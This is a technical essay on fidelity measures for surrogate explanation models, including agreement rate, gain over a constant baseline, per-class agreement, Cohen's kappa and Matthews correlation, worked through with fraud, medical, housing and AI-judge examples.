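A more direct measure would be the agreement rate on only the inputs that the original model gets wrong. With two classes, readers can calculate it from published figures as (1 + F − a − b)/(2(1 − a)), where F is the overall agreement rate, a is the original model's accuracy and b is the surrogate's. With three or more classes, they have to count the agreements directly, because both models can be wrong and still disagree. Even a high value is weak evidence of shared reasoning, since some patients are so unusual that any sensible model would mislabel them.

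Accuracy can be measured only where true labels exist. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, and TREPAN's made-up patients have no diagnosis. Fidelity can be measured in both cases. It can therefore also help when the goal is an accurate model, a purpose from which Zhou excludes it. Suppose a developer wants an accurate tree and has a few labelled examples, many unlabelled ones, and a network known to be 94% accurate. If the tree agrees with the network on 97% of the unlabelled examples, its accuracy on them must be at least 91%, provided that the network is equally accurate there. Establishing this directly would take many more true labels.

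### Can fidelity be too high?

In all of the work above, the original model is fixed and the surrogate has to match it. Regional tree regularization also changes the original model. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) add a penalty to the network's training equal to the average number of tests that the tree copying it applies to an input, so training favours networks that a short tree can imitate.

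The method uses a separate tree for each of several regions that people already recognise, such as surgical and medical patients in intensive care. It mainly penalises the regions with the longest trees. When Wu and colleagues penalised the sum over all regions instead, the network became too simple in the easy regions and stayed complicated in the hard ones.

They measured how often the finished network agreed with its trees:

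| Data set | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Bank | 89.2% |
| Gamma | 88.1% |
| Adult | 91.0% |
| Wine | 87.6% |
| Critical care | 90.0% |
| HIV | 89.7% |

The first four are standard public data sets. The critical-care task is to predict whether a patient is receiving each of four therapies, and the HIV task is to predict 15 outcomes related to how patients respond to drugs.

Wu and colleagues consider 100% fidelity undesirable, which makes sense given how they use the two models. They want to deploy the network and use the trees to check it, and they expect the network to do better than a tree on difficult examples. The network can only do better where the two disagree, so its accuracy can exceed the tree's by at most 1 − F. At 89% agreement the advantage is at most 11 points, and at 100% there is none. A stronger penalty brings fidelity close to 100% but lowers accuracy, and they leave it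 to the user to decide how much fidelity is best.

For a network that already exists, every disagreement is a place where the explanation fails, so this isn't an argument for making its surrogate less faithful. Disagreement is useful to Wu and colleagues only if the network is right more often than the tree when they differ, and the agreement rates alone don't show this. The network could be wrong on all of the 11% of cases where they differ, and fidelity would be the same.

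Another difficulty is that, if the network works as intended, it disagrees with the tree mostly on difficult patients, who are probably the ones for whom a doctor would most want an explanation. Clinicians did find the trees useful. An intensive-care specialist confirmed that the ventilation tree used the patient's mental status, as he would expect, and an HIV specialist preferred a tree from the regularised network to one trained directly on the data for the same region.

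### Faithful to the network, worse at the task

The dilemma also applies to models that predict numbers, where R² replaces the agreement rate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested how well a surrogate's fidelity to a network reflects its success at the network's task. He trained three models on each data set:

- a linear model, fitted directly to the true values
- a neural network, also fitted to the true values
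- a linear surrogate, fitted to the network's predictions

The first and third models are both linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and they differ only in what they were fitted to. Eshbaugh measures fidelity as the R² between the surrogate and the network, and calls this R² the linearity score.

The first test was an artificial task on which a linear model should fail. The true value was x·sin(x) plus a little random noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network reached an R² of 0.98 against the true values, while both linear models scored about −0.01. The fidelity score was also −0.01, correctly indicating that the surrogate had captured nothing of the network.

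The second task was to predict people's medical insurance costs:

| Model | R² against the network | R² against true costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to true costs | – | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but it predicted actual costs much worse than the network did, and worse than the linear model trained without the network. The 0.92 therefore did not mean that the surrogate had captured what made the network accurate. The network's advantage over that linear model was 0.09, and the surrogate left 0.08 of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained. These are shares of different totals, but the unexplained share is large enough to contain most of the advantage.

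The design guarantees part of this result. A linear model fitted to the true costs by least squares is the best linear model for those costs on the training data, so no linear surrogate can beat it there, and one will rarely beat it by much on similar test data. The informative part is that the surrogate lost by as much as 0.11.

The loss is surprisingly large. On data where both linear fits are the best possible, the surrogate's extra error comes only from the part of the network's own error that a linear correction could remove. The network left 0.13 of the variation in costs unexplained, so the surrogate's R² could not have been lower than 0.78 − 0.13 = 0.65. The reported 0.67 is close to that minimum, and would mean that a linear correction could remove about 85% of the network's squared error. This is unusual, because networks normally learn linear relationships easily. The calculation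 is only approximate for test data, and Eshbaugh reports single values for this task, without any spread, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

The third task was to predict California house prices under distribution shift, where models face inputs unlike their training data. Eshbaugh trained the models on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested them on similar homes, on the 10% with the lowest incomes and on the 10% with the highest. The full results are on a workshop poster (Eshbaugh, 2026). Errors here are root mean squared errors, the square root of the average squared error.

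| Income group | R² between surrogate and network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same for the middle and highest income groups, but the surrogate's error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 smaller in the highest. The network did much worse on the high-income homes, which were unlike its training data, while the surrogate did only somewhat worse. The fidelity score would not help someone choose which model to use for high-income areas.

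For the lowest incomes, fidelity fell by more than half, although the surrogate's error was slightly smaller than in the middle group. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's highly nonlinear behavior at those incomes.

An R² of about 0.65 is only moderate fidelity, so the housing test is better evidence about comparing scores between groups than about highly faithful surrogates. R² also divides by the variation in the network's predictions within each group, so two groups can have the same score even if the surrogate is closer to the network in one of them. A low score may partly reflect predictions that vary little within the group. The paper gives the network's error for the highest incomes as 0.927 ± 0.069, so the surrogate's lead of 0.086 is not much larger than the stated uncertainty.

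If the crude copy really does predict prices better than the network, that would matter even to an auditor interested only in the network, because the part of the network that the copy leaves out is probably making predictions worse on those homes. The auditor could find this fault only by comparing both models with the true prices.

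## How does a dominant class raise the agreement rate?

Some networks give the same label to nearly every input. For example, a network that screens card payments for fraud might label 95% of them "genuine". A surrogate that labels every payment "genuine" would then agree with the network on 95% of payments, although it contains no information about how the network recognises fraud.

The dominant class is the label that the original model gives most often, and a constant surrogate gives this label to every input. It matches the original model only on the inputs where the original model also gives that label, so its agreement rate is exactly *m*, the share of evaluation inputs to which the original model gives the dominant class. This holds for any number of labels. If a network uses ten labels equally often, a constant surrogate agrees with it on 10% of inputs, but if the network gives one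 label to 70% of inputs, the agreement rate rises to 70%.

### Whose label frequencies matter?

The value of *m* is calculated from the network's predicted labels, not the true labels. Class frequencies can differ considerably between the two, and a network often predicts a rare class less often than it occurs.

When a network almost always predicts the common class, the usual cause is the 50% cut-off that many classifiers apply to their probabilities. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of dying. A network that estimates this risk perfectly will label all 100 "survives", and about 30 of them will die. The network will hardly ever predict a death unless the features identify patients whose risk is above 50%.

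In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied how well surrogates copy models for different groups of people and reported both frequencies for four data sets. Their original models were neural networks and logistic regressions, which are linear models that output a probability. The table gives the share of test cases with the most common label.

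| Prediction task | True labels | Neural network's labels | Logistic regression's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| Income above $50,000 | 78% | 80% | 81% |
| Reoffending | 55% | 62% | 65% |
| Passing the bar exam | 95% | 88% | 75% |

In the first three rows, both models predict the common label more often than it occurs. The bar exam is different because Balagopalan and colleagues rebalanced the training data. About 5% of the law students failed the exam, but even well-tuned models predicted failure for fewer than 1% of them. The researchers therefore repeated examples of students who failed until both labels were equally common, and the models trained on this data predicted failure too often.

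In the intensive-care data, a constant surrogate would agree with the neural network on 92% of patients. If another surrogate agreed on 91%, an analyst who compared this with the true survival rate of 88% would think the surrogate had learned something, even though a constant one would do better. The analyst can easily avoid this mistake by calculating *m*, which requires only the network labels they already have.

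### Four surrogates

An invented example shows what the agreement rate hides. A network labels 1,000 card payments and marks 50 as fraud (the positive label), so *m* is 0.95. Three surrogates try to copy it:

- Surrogate C is constant and marks no payments as fraud.
- Surrogate A marks 15 payments, 10 of which the network also marked.
- Surrogate B marks 55 payments, 40 of which the network also marked.

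Surrogate D copies a different network, which checks payments that have already aroused suspicion and marks 500 of 1,000 as fraud. D marks 505 payments, and 480 of them are among the network's 500. The four agreement tables, each written as one row, are:

| Surrogate | Both mark fraud | Only the network | Only the surrogate | Neither | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95.0% |
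| A | 10 | 40 | 5 | 945 | 95.5% |
| B | 40 | 10 | 15 | 935 | 97.5% |
| D | 480 | 20 | 25 | 475 | 95.5% |

A and D have the same agreement rate, but A misses 40 of its network's 50 fraud labels, while D misses 20 of 500. A's agreement rate is half a point higher than that of C, which finds none of the fraud labels, and only two points lower than that of B, which finds four times as many as A.

### Agreement within each class

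Per-class agreement distinguishes these cases. Among the inputs that the original model gives a certain label, it measures the share that the surrogate labels the same way. On the payments that the network marks as fraud, it is 0% for C, 20% for A, 80% for B and 96% for D. On the other payments, it is 100% for C, 99.5% for A, 98.4% for B and 95% for D.

The overall agreement rate is an average of these values, weighted by how often the original model gives each label. For A, this is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.995 = 0.955. The fraud class has a weight of 0.05, so a surrogate that never agrees with the original model on that class loses only five percentage points.

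Class-averaged agreement gives every class the same weight. It is 0.60 for A, 0.89 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.96 for D. A constant surrogate scores 0.50 with two classes and 0.10 with ten, whatever the label frequencies are. D's class average equals its agreement rate before rounding because its network predicts both labels equally often.

### Gain over the constant surrogate

Another correction keeps the overall agreement rate and subtracts what a constant surrogate would achieve:

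gain = (F − m) / (1 − m)

The denominator is the largest improvement that any surrogate could make on the constant one, so the gain is 0 for a constant surrogate and 1 for a perfect copy. The gain is also the fraction by which a surrogate reduces the constant surrogate's disagreements. C disagrees with the network on 50 payments, A on 45 and B on 25, so A has 10% fewer disagreements than C and B has 50% fewer. For D's network, a constant surrogate would disagree on 500 payments and D disagrees on 45, which is 91% fewer.

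| Surrogate | Agreement rate | m | Per-class agreement on fraud | Class average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| A | 95.5% | 95.0% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 97.5% | 95.0% | 80% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| D | 95.5% | 50.0% | 96% | 0.96 | 0.91 |

When a publication gives F and *m* but no agreement table, the gain sets a minimum for how well the surrogate copies the rarer labels. Matches on the dominant class can contribute at most *m* to the agreement rate, so at least F − *m* must come from the other inputs. Those inputs make up 1 − *m* of the total, so the surrogate matches the original model on at least (F − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of them. From B's 97.5% agreement and an *m* of 95% alone, a reader could conclude that B copies at least half of the fraud labels. For A, the guaranteed minimum is only 10%.

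A surrogate with a low or negative gain can still be useful. Suppose a surrogate marks 100 payments, including 40 of the network's 50. It disagrees with the network on 70 payments, so its agreement rate is 93%, below the constant surrogate's, and its gain is −0.40. But it finds 80% of the payments the network marks, as many as B does. An auditor who mainly wants to know which payments the network will stop might prefer it to A.

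Its class-averaged agreement is 0.87, nearly the same as B's 0.89, which overrates it because it marks too many payments. Of the 100 payments the surrogate marks as fraud, the network marks only 40, so its rules would be wrong more often than right as a description of what the network considers fraud. For B, the share is 40 of 55, or 73%. This share is the surrogate's precision, and per-class agreement on the positive label is its recall. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports both for rules extracted from forests of trees, along with the agreement rate and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. All four measures treat the original model's labels as correct.

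Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, subtracts a different baseline, which also depends on how often the surrogate gives each label.

### Why R² needs no such correction

For surrogates that predict numbers, R² has a baseline of this kind, because a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use R² to measure fidelity near a single input in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, and point out that a negative value means the surrogate does worse than a constant prediction. The gain is calculated the same way, but with disagreements in place of squared errors and the dominant class in place of the average.

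Other measures for numerical outputs can lack the protection that R² has. Munoz and colleagues divide each error by the larger of the network's and the surrogate's predictions, average the results, and subtract that average from 1. If a network predicts a price of 90 for half the inputs and 110 for the other half, a surrogate that always predicts 100 scores about 0.90 on this measure but has an R² of 0.

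### What published work reports

Many definitions of fidelity contain no baseline. Munoz and colleagues describe a score closer to 1 as higher fidelity, and *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (2021) defines fidelity as the similarity between the two models' predictions on unseen data.

In that paper, the omission could affect which surrogate people get as well as how they judge it. The method scores each candidate set of rules, and the score rises with fidelity and falls sharply when the rules become too long. On the fraud network, going from C to B would raise fidelity by only 2.5 points and would require several extra rules. A search that trades fidelity against size could easily choose rules that don't cover fraud at all.

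Chatzimparmpas and colleagues evaluate their surrogates by overall agreement, but warn that such measures may be inadequate when the data is imbalanced or when some mistakes are more serious than others.

Reporting class balance beside fidelity takes one extra column. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) compares several surrogates for a network trained to sort artificial pictures of flowers into two classes. For each surrogate, it gives the share of inputs that the network labelled positive, which is the frequency needed to calculate *m*. A linear global surrogate agreed with the network on 73.6% of the training pictures, and the network labelled 47.4% of them positive. A surrogate that always answered negative would therefore have agreed on 52.6%, so the gain is 0.44. The paper's own method, which fits a linear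 surrogate near one picture at a time, averaged 97.0% agreement on samples that were 50.2% positive, for a gain of about 0.94. These samples came from around the boundary between the classes, so the two agreement rates describe different inputs, but a dominant class did little to raise either one.

Other work on imbalanced data reports fidelity separately for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites Moradi and Samwald (2021), who use either the true labels or the original model's predictions as the reference. Using the true labels measures the surrogate's accuracy on each class, not its fidelity.

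### Rules for the rare class

*TE2Rules* (Lal, Chen and Mithal, 2022) gives the clearest evidence that overall agreement can hide a failure on rare labels. It explains ensembles of decision trees that assign one of two labels, and reports fidelity both on all test inputs and on those the ensemble labels positive. The positive class is the minority in all three of its data sets, which cover reoffending, bank marketing and income.

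Lal and colleagues compared their method, TE2Rules, with two earlier ones, inTrees and deFragTrees, on ensembles of 100, 200 and 500 trees. All three had very high fidelity on the test data as a whole. On the inputs that the ensemble labelled positive, the two earlier methods had poor fidelity, and inTrees was the worse. Lal and colleagues explain that these methods extract rules mostly for the majority class. Even when deFragTrees was allowed ten times as many rules as TE2Rules, it still had lower fidelity on the positive inputs.

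TE2Rules looks only for rules that predict the positive label, in three steps:

1. It records which tree nodes each input passes through, and searches for combinations of nodes that occur together when the ensemble predicts "positive".
2. It turns each combination into a rule, and keeps the rule if the ensemble labels at least 95% of the matching inputs positive.
3. It repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most positive inputs not yet covered, until the rules cover all of them.

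In one example, TE2Rules reduced an ensemble of 50 small trees to ten rules. The ensemble was trained on COMPAS, a data set about defendants' risk of reoffending. The rules agreed with the ensemble on 94.9% of test cases overall, 99.4% of those the ensemble labelled positive and 91.5% of those it labelled negative.

The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the ensemble's label frequencies, so those frequencies can be calculated. If *p* is the share of positive labels, then 0.949 = 0.994p + 0.915(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.43. The labels were fairly balanced, so a constant surrogate would have agreed with the ensemble on only about 57% of cases. The gain is therefore about 0.88.

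Writing rules for only one class also has a drawback. The ensemble agrees with about 90% of the positive labels that the ten rules give to test cases, although each rule had to reach 95% on the training data. One reason is that a case counts as positive if any rule applies, so the rules' mistakes add up.

The weighted average also hides low agreement in small groups that are not defined by a rare label. *Forest-ORE* (2024), which extracts rules from random forests, reports average fidelity of 0.951 where the forest's own prediction was correct and 0.741 where it was wrong. The overall figure was 0.932 because the forests were usually right. On the 4.8% of inputs that none of the selected rules covered, fidelity was 0.545. For studying the forests' errors, the relevant figure is 0.741.

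### Ranking instead of counting

Balagopalan and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to tune their models because all four data sets were imbalanced. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random input that the network labels positive than to a random input that the network labels negative, with ties counting half. A constant surrogate gives every input the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 however rare the positive label is.

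The choice of measure makes a large difference on the intensive-care data. A small decision tree that copied the neural network had an AUROC of 73.4%. Balagopalan and colleagues also retrained the network so that its predictions differed less between men and women, and a tree copied the new network's labels on 94.9% of patients. If the retrained network predicted survival for 92% of patients, as the original did, the gain is 0.36. The two trees copied different networks, so this comparison is rough, but both corrected figures are much less impressive than 94.9%.

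AUROC can also be unreliable when the network almost never gives the rare label. Before the researchers balanced the law students' data, AUROC varied widely between runs. Fewer than about 20 of the roughly 2,000 students in the test set received the label "fail", and every comparison between a positive and a negative input depended on those few. Per-class agreement on the rare label has the same weakness because it also depends on few inputs.

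In the extreme case, the network gives every input the same label. Then *m* is 1, the gain formula divides zero by zero, and a surrogate has no decisions to explain. This happened when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted the law data to features that carried no information about race. The surrogates copied these models equally well for every group, but the researchers called the explanations trivial.

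### Comparing groups of people

A dominant class can also distort comparisons between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues measured the fidelity gap, the difference in a surrogate's fidelity between two groups, such as women and men. They treat a gap as unfair because some people get a worse explanation than others.

A surrogate that always predicts the dominant class has a fidelity gap whenever the original model gives that class to one group more often than to another. On the income data, the neural network's rate of "above $50,000" labels differed by 16.1 percentage points between men and women, so a surrogate that labelled everyone "below $50,000" would agree with the network 16.1 points more often for one sex than for the other.

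The calculation shows that label frequencies alone can produce a fidelity gap, although the actual surrogates were not constant and the decision tree's gap was only 3.4 points. Balagopalan and colleagues found the largest gaps on the income and bar exam data sets, the two where the original models treated groups least equally. They suggest that differences in class frequencies between groups may be an important factor, but leave the question for later work. Calculating the gain separately for each group would be a simple first check.

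### TREPAN against the baseline

A dominant class alone does not account for the agreement rates that Craven and Shavlik reported for TREPAN on the two data sets whose class frequencies are easiest to check. Of the 303 heart-disease patients, 164 (54.1%) did not have the disease, and of the 435 members of the House, 267 (61.4%) were Democrats.

These are true frequencies, and *m* depends on the network's. However, a network's share of any label can differ from the true share by at most its error rate, because the two sets of labels differ only where the network is wrong. This gives a worst case for each data set:

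| Data set | True majority share | Network's error rate | Largest possible m | TREPAN agreement rate | Smallest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 54.1% | 15.5% | 69.6% | 94.1% | 0.81 |
| Voting | 61.4% | 7.8% | 69.2% | 95.9% | 0.87 |

Even if every error of the heart-disease network had been a sick patient labelled healthy, TREPAN's tree would have disagreed with the network about a fifth as often as a surrogate that always predicts the same class. A dominant class therefore can't explain the high agreement on either data set.

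The promoter tree had the lowest agreement rate in the first experiments, at 85.7%. The gain is 0.71 if its network used both labels equally often, and smaller if the network favoured one label.

The elevator controller's agreement rate needs the most caution. The tree agreed with the controller on 89.4% of decisions about whether to stop at the next floor or continue. If the controller stopped half the time, the gain is 0.79. If it continued 85% of the time, a tree that always chose to continue would agree on 85% of decisions, and the gain is only 0.29.

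## What does Cohen's kappa correct, and where does it mislead?

Two models can agree often even if their labels are unrelated. The network that screens card payments marks 50 of 1,000 as fraud, and surrogate A marks 15. If A had picked its 15 payments at random, the two would still have agreed on about 936 of the 1,000, because both label almost everything "genuine". Cohen's kappa measures how much of the agreement goes beyond what chance would produce. *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (Cohen, 1960) introduced it for two human judges sorting the same cases into categories, and researchers now also use it for classifiers.

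### Calculating chance agreement

The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate F, and p_e is the chance agreement, the rate expected if the two models' labels were independent but each model kept its own label frequencies.

The chance agreement comes from the totals at the edges of the agreement table. Let r₁ be the share of inputs to which the original model gives label 1, and c₁ the share to which the surrogate gives it. If the labels are unrelated, both models give label 1 to a share r₁ × c₁ of the inputs, just as two fair coins both land heads a quarter of the time. The same holds for every other label. The models agree whenever they both give label 1, or both give label 2, and so on, so with K labels

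p_e = r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + r_K c_K

In the loan example from the first section, the network labeled 50 of the 100 applications "repay" and 50 "default", while the tree labeled 52 "repay" and 48 "default". The chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.52 + 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.50. The observed agreement is 0.86, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.72, which means the tree achieved 72% of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 when agreement is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse.

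For surrogate A, the chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.015 + 0.95 × 0.985 = 0.9365. A's agreement rate of 95.5% is only 1.85 points higher, out of a possible 6.35, so kappa is 0.29. The same calculation for the other surrogates, with the gain over a constant surrogate for comparison, gives:

| Surrogate | Agreement rate | Chance agreement | Kappa | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (constant) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |
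| A | 95.5% | 93.65% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| B | 97.5% | 90.05% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| D | 95.5% | 50.0% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A and D have the same agreement rate, but D's kappa is three times as high.

Kappa is never lower than the gain, and it can be much higher. Its chance agreement is an average of the network's label frequencies, weighted by how often the surrogate gives each label. This average can't exceed the largest frequency, *m*, so the baseline that kappa subtracts is never higher than the constant surrogate's. The earlier surrogate that marks 100 payments, including 40 of the network's 50, has a gain of −0.40 but a kappa of 0.50. It marks far too many payments, but its marks are strongly related to the network's, and kappa measures that relation.

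This inequality is useful when a publication doesn't give the surrogate's label frequencies, which are needed to calculate kappa, because the gain is still a minimum value for kappa. TREPAN's heart-disease and voting trees had gains of at least 0.81 and 0.87 over a constant surrogate, so their kappas were at least that high.

### When 95.1% agreement means little

A 2026 study of AI shopping recommendations shows how far kappa and the agreement rate can diverge with three labels. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither is a surrogate of the other, but the arithmetic is the same. The researchers, who work at a company called Unusual, wanted to know why a model fails to recommend a brand that is relevant to a customer's question. They sorted the failures into three stages:

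- **Not found:** the brand appears neither in the model's searches nor in its answer.
- **Found only:** the brand appears in the searches but not in the answer.
- **Mentioned only:** the answer mentions the brand but doesn't recommend it.

For 7,763 combinations of a question and a brand, neither provider's model recommended the brand. The agreement table for these cases is:

| | Anthropic: not found | Anthropic: found only | Anthropic: mentioned only | Total |
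|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: not found** | 7,313 | 117 | 82 | 7,512 |
| **OpenAI: found only** | 114 | 21 | 36 | 171 |
| **OpenAI: mentioned only** | 30 | 4 | 46 | 80 |
| **Total** | 7,457 | 142 | 164 | 7,763 |

The two providers failed at the same stage in 7,380 cases, or 95.1%. But "not found" made up 96.8% of OpenAI's labels and 96.1% of Anthropic's, so chance agreement is 93.0% and kappa is only 0.29. Among the 450 cases where at least one provider had a label other than "not found", Jack and colleagues found that the providers agreed on 67, or 14.9%.

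According to the table, labeling every case "not found" would match OpenAI's labels 96.8% of the time, more often than Anthropic's models did. The researchers don't make this comparison. The providers' labels are still related. If they weren't, about three cases would fall in the middle cell and two in the bottom right cell, but the table has 21 and 46. A kappa of 0.29 fairly describes this weak relation.

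Jack and colleagues acknowledge that the 95.1% agreement is less informative than it looks. They rely instead on agreement rising as brands become more obscure, from 81.2% for category leaders to 99.6% for regional brands, and argue that it would be flat if skewed labels were the whole explanation. This argument is weak because the labels also become more skewed as brands become more obscure. Both providers failed to find the brand in 76.8% of cases for category leaders and 99.6% for regional brands. In the remaining cases, where at least one provider found the brand, agreement fell from about 19% for category leaders to about 5% for mid-market brands, even though overall agreement rose.

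Nearly the same agreement rate can be strong evidence when the labels are balanced. In *Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether AI models had named the right culture for museum objects. They agreed on 94.59% of the labels, slightly less often than the two AI providers, but their kappa was 0.892. From these two figures, chance agreement works out to about 50%.

### Does kappa punish skewed labels?

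The best-known complaint about kappa is that it falls when one label dominates, even if agreement stays high. Feinstein and Cicchetti raised it in their 1990 article on human raters, *High agreement but low kappa*.

Suppose a network labels payments as fraudulent or legitimate, and a surrogate matches its label on 90% of the payments in each class. If the network marks 500 of 1,000 payments as fraud, the agreement rate is 90% and kappa is 0.80. If it marks only 50, the agreement rate is still 90%, but chance agreement rises from 50% to 82.4% and kappa falls to 0.43. The lower kappa seems unfair, because the surrogate copies each class equally well in both cases.

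However, the surrogate's fraud labels match the network's less often when the network marks few payments. When the network marks half the payments, the surrogate marks 500, and the network also marks 450 of them. When the network marks only 50, the surrogate marks 140, and the network also marks 45 of them. About two thirds of the surrogate's fraud labels then don't match the network's, and the lower kappa reflects this.

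Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make a similar reply for human raters. If two raters each rate 90% of cases positive, they must agree on at least 80% of cases, and they would agree on 82% if they decided independently. But 80% agreement can be a good result when both raters use each label half the time. Vach and Gerke conclude that any reasonable measure has to depend on label frequencies as well as agreement, and that critics have exaggerated the problem.

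Kappa depends on the inputs as well as on the surrogate and the network, so the same surrogate can have a kappa of 0.80 on suspicious payments and 0.43 on ordinary ones. Comparing kappas between two data sets is therefore risky unless the label frequencies are similar.

With two labels and a very dominant class, kappa can also be read as an approximation of the surrogate's F1 score on the fraud class. F1 doesn't depend on the number of inputs that both models label "genuine", and kappa approaches F1 as that number grows with the other three cells fixed. A has an F1 score of 0.31 and a kappa of 0.29, and B has an F1 score of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.75.

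### Can a surrogate reach a kappa of 1?

A surrogate can reach a kappa of 1 only if it gives each label as often as the network does. Surrogate A marks 15 of the 1,000 payments and the network marks 50. Even if all 15 were among the network's 50, the two would disagree on 35 payments, which gives an agreement rate of 96.5% and a kappa of 0.45. No surrogate that marks 15 payments could reach a higher kappa against this network.

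Dividing kappa by its ceiling can make sense for human raters, since one doctor may simply be more cautious than another. A's kappa is about 65% of its ceiling, which sounds much better than 0.29. For a surrogate, though, this correction removes part of what the analyst wants to measure. Suppose a surrogate marks only one payment as fraud, and the network marks that payment too. The surrogate's kappa is only 0.04, but that is its ceiling, so the corrected score is 1 even though the surrogate missed 49 of the network's 50 fraud labels.

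Unequal label frequencies can also raise kappa when the agreement rate stays the same. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, describe this as part of the "kappa paradox" in the literature on human judges. Suppose a network labels 60 of 100 loan applications "repay" and 40 "default", and two surrogates each agree with it on 60 applications:

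| | Matches among 60 "repay" | Matches among 40 "default" | "Repay" labels given | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First surrogate | 48 | 12 | 76 | 0.11 |
| Second surrogate | 24 | 36 | 28 | 0.26 |

The second surrogate's label frequencies are further from the network's, but its kappa is more than twice as high. The first surrogate matches 80% of the network's "repay" labels and 30% of its "default" labels, an average of 55%. The second matches 40% and 90%, an average of 65%. A surrogate that assigned labels at random would average 50%, so the second carries more information about the network's decisions, which helps explain its higher kappa.

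### Neither model is the reference

Like the agreement rate, kappa stays the same if the rows and columns of the table are swapped. This makes sense when comparing two doctors if nobody knows the correct diagnosis, but a surrogate is supposed to copy the original model, not the other way round.

Swapping the rows and columns of A's table gives a surrogate that marks 50 payments where the network marks 15, with 10 in common. Kappa is still 0.29, but per-class agreement on the fraud label distinguishes the two surrogates. The new surrogate finds two thirds of the payments the network marks, while A finds only a fifth. However, only a fifth of the new surrogate's marks match the network's, compared with two thirds of A's.

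Like the gain, kappa can be undefined. For kappa, this happens when both models give every input the same single label. If only the surrogate is constant, as with C, kappa is 0. When both models give nearly every input the same label, changing a few labels can change kappa a lot. If the network and a surrogate each mark 4 of 1,000 payments and 3 of those payments are the same, kappa is 0.75. If only 2 are the same, kappa falls to 0.50, while the agreement rate falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%.

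### Matthews correlation

Delgado and Tibau argue that people should not use kappa to compare classifiers, and they contrast it with the Matthews correlation coefficient. For two labels, this is the ordinary correlation between the two models' labels, with "fraud" written as 1 and "genuine" as 0. Let n₁₁ be the number of inputs that both models mark, n₁₀ the number that only the original model marks, n₀₁ the number that only the surrogate marks, and n₀₀ the number that neither marks. Then

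MCC = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

For A, this is (10 × 945 − 40 × 5) / √(50 × 950 × 15 × 985) = 0.35. It is 0.75 for B and 0.91 for D, the same as kappa to two decimals. For C, the formula divides by zero because C never marks a payment, so one column total is 0. Both measures have versions for any number of labels.

Delgado and Tibau show that, with two labels, kappa and the Matthews correlation are different averages of the same two numbers. For a surrogate, these numbers are recall and precision, each corrected for chance. Surrogate A has a recall of 20%, while marking 1.5% of payments at random would give a recall of 1.5%, so its corrected recall is (20 − 1.5)/(100 − 1.5) = 0.19. Its precision is 66.7%, compared with 5% for random marks, so its corrected precision is 0.65. The harmonic mean of 0.19 and 0.65 is kappa, 0.29, and the geometric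 mean is the Matthews correlation, 0.35. A harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller number, so kappa is lower than the Matthews correlation when a surrogate is good on one measure and poor on the other.

The two measures are equal when the agreement table is symmetric, as Delgado and Tibau prove, and they are often close in practice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, compared three AI judges' yes-or-no decisions with labels on which the other two judges agreed:

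| Judge | Agreement rate | Kappa | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 78.8% | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.9% | 0.855 | 0.859 |
| Qwen3-max | 90.5% | 0.806 | 0.807 |

Delgado and Tibau's main criticism of kappa is that it can rise while a classifier gets worse. In one of their examples, three cells of the two-by-two confusion matrix contain one case each, and the fourth contains a growing number of positive cases that the classifier misses. As the missed cases increase from 4 to 100, the Matthews correlation falls from −0.30 to −0.49, as it should, but kappa rises from −0.21 to −0.02.

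This is a real flaw, but it will rarely affect surrogates. Both values of kappa are negative, so the classifier does worse than chance throughout. When kappa is positive, adding missed cases to a two-label table reduces the numerator of the formula and increases the denominator, so kappa can only fall. If a surrogate's kappa is negative, its poor agreement with the network is a more urgent problem than the choice of coefficient.

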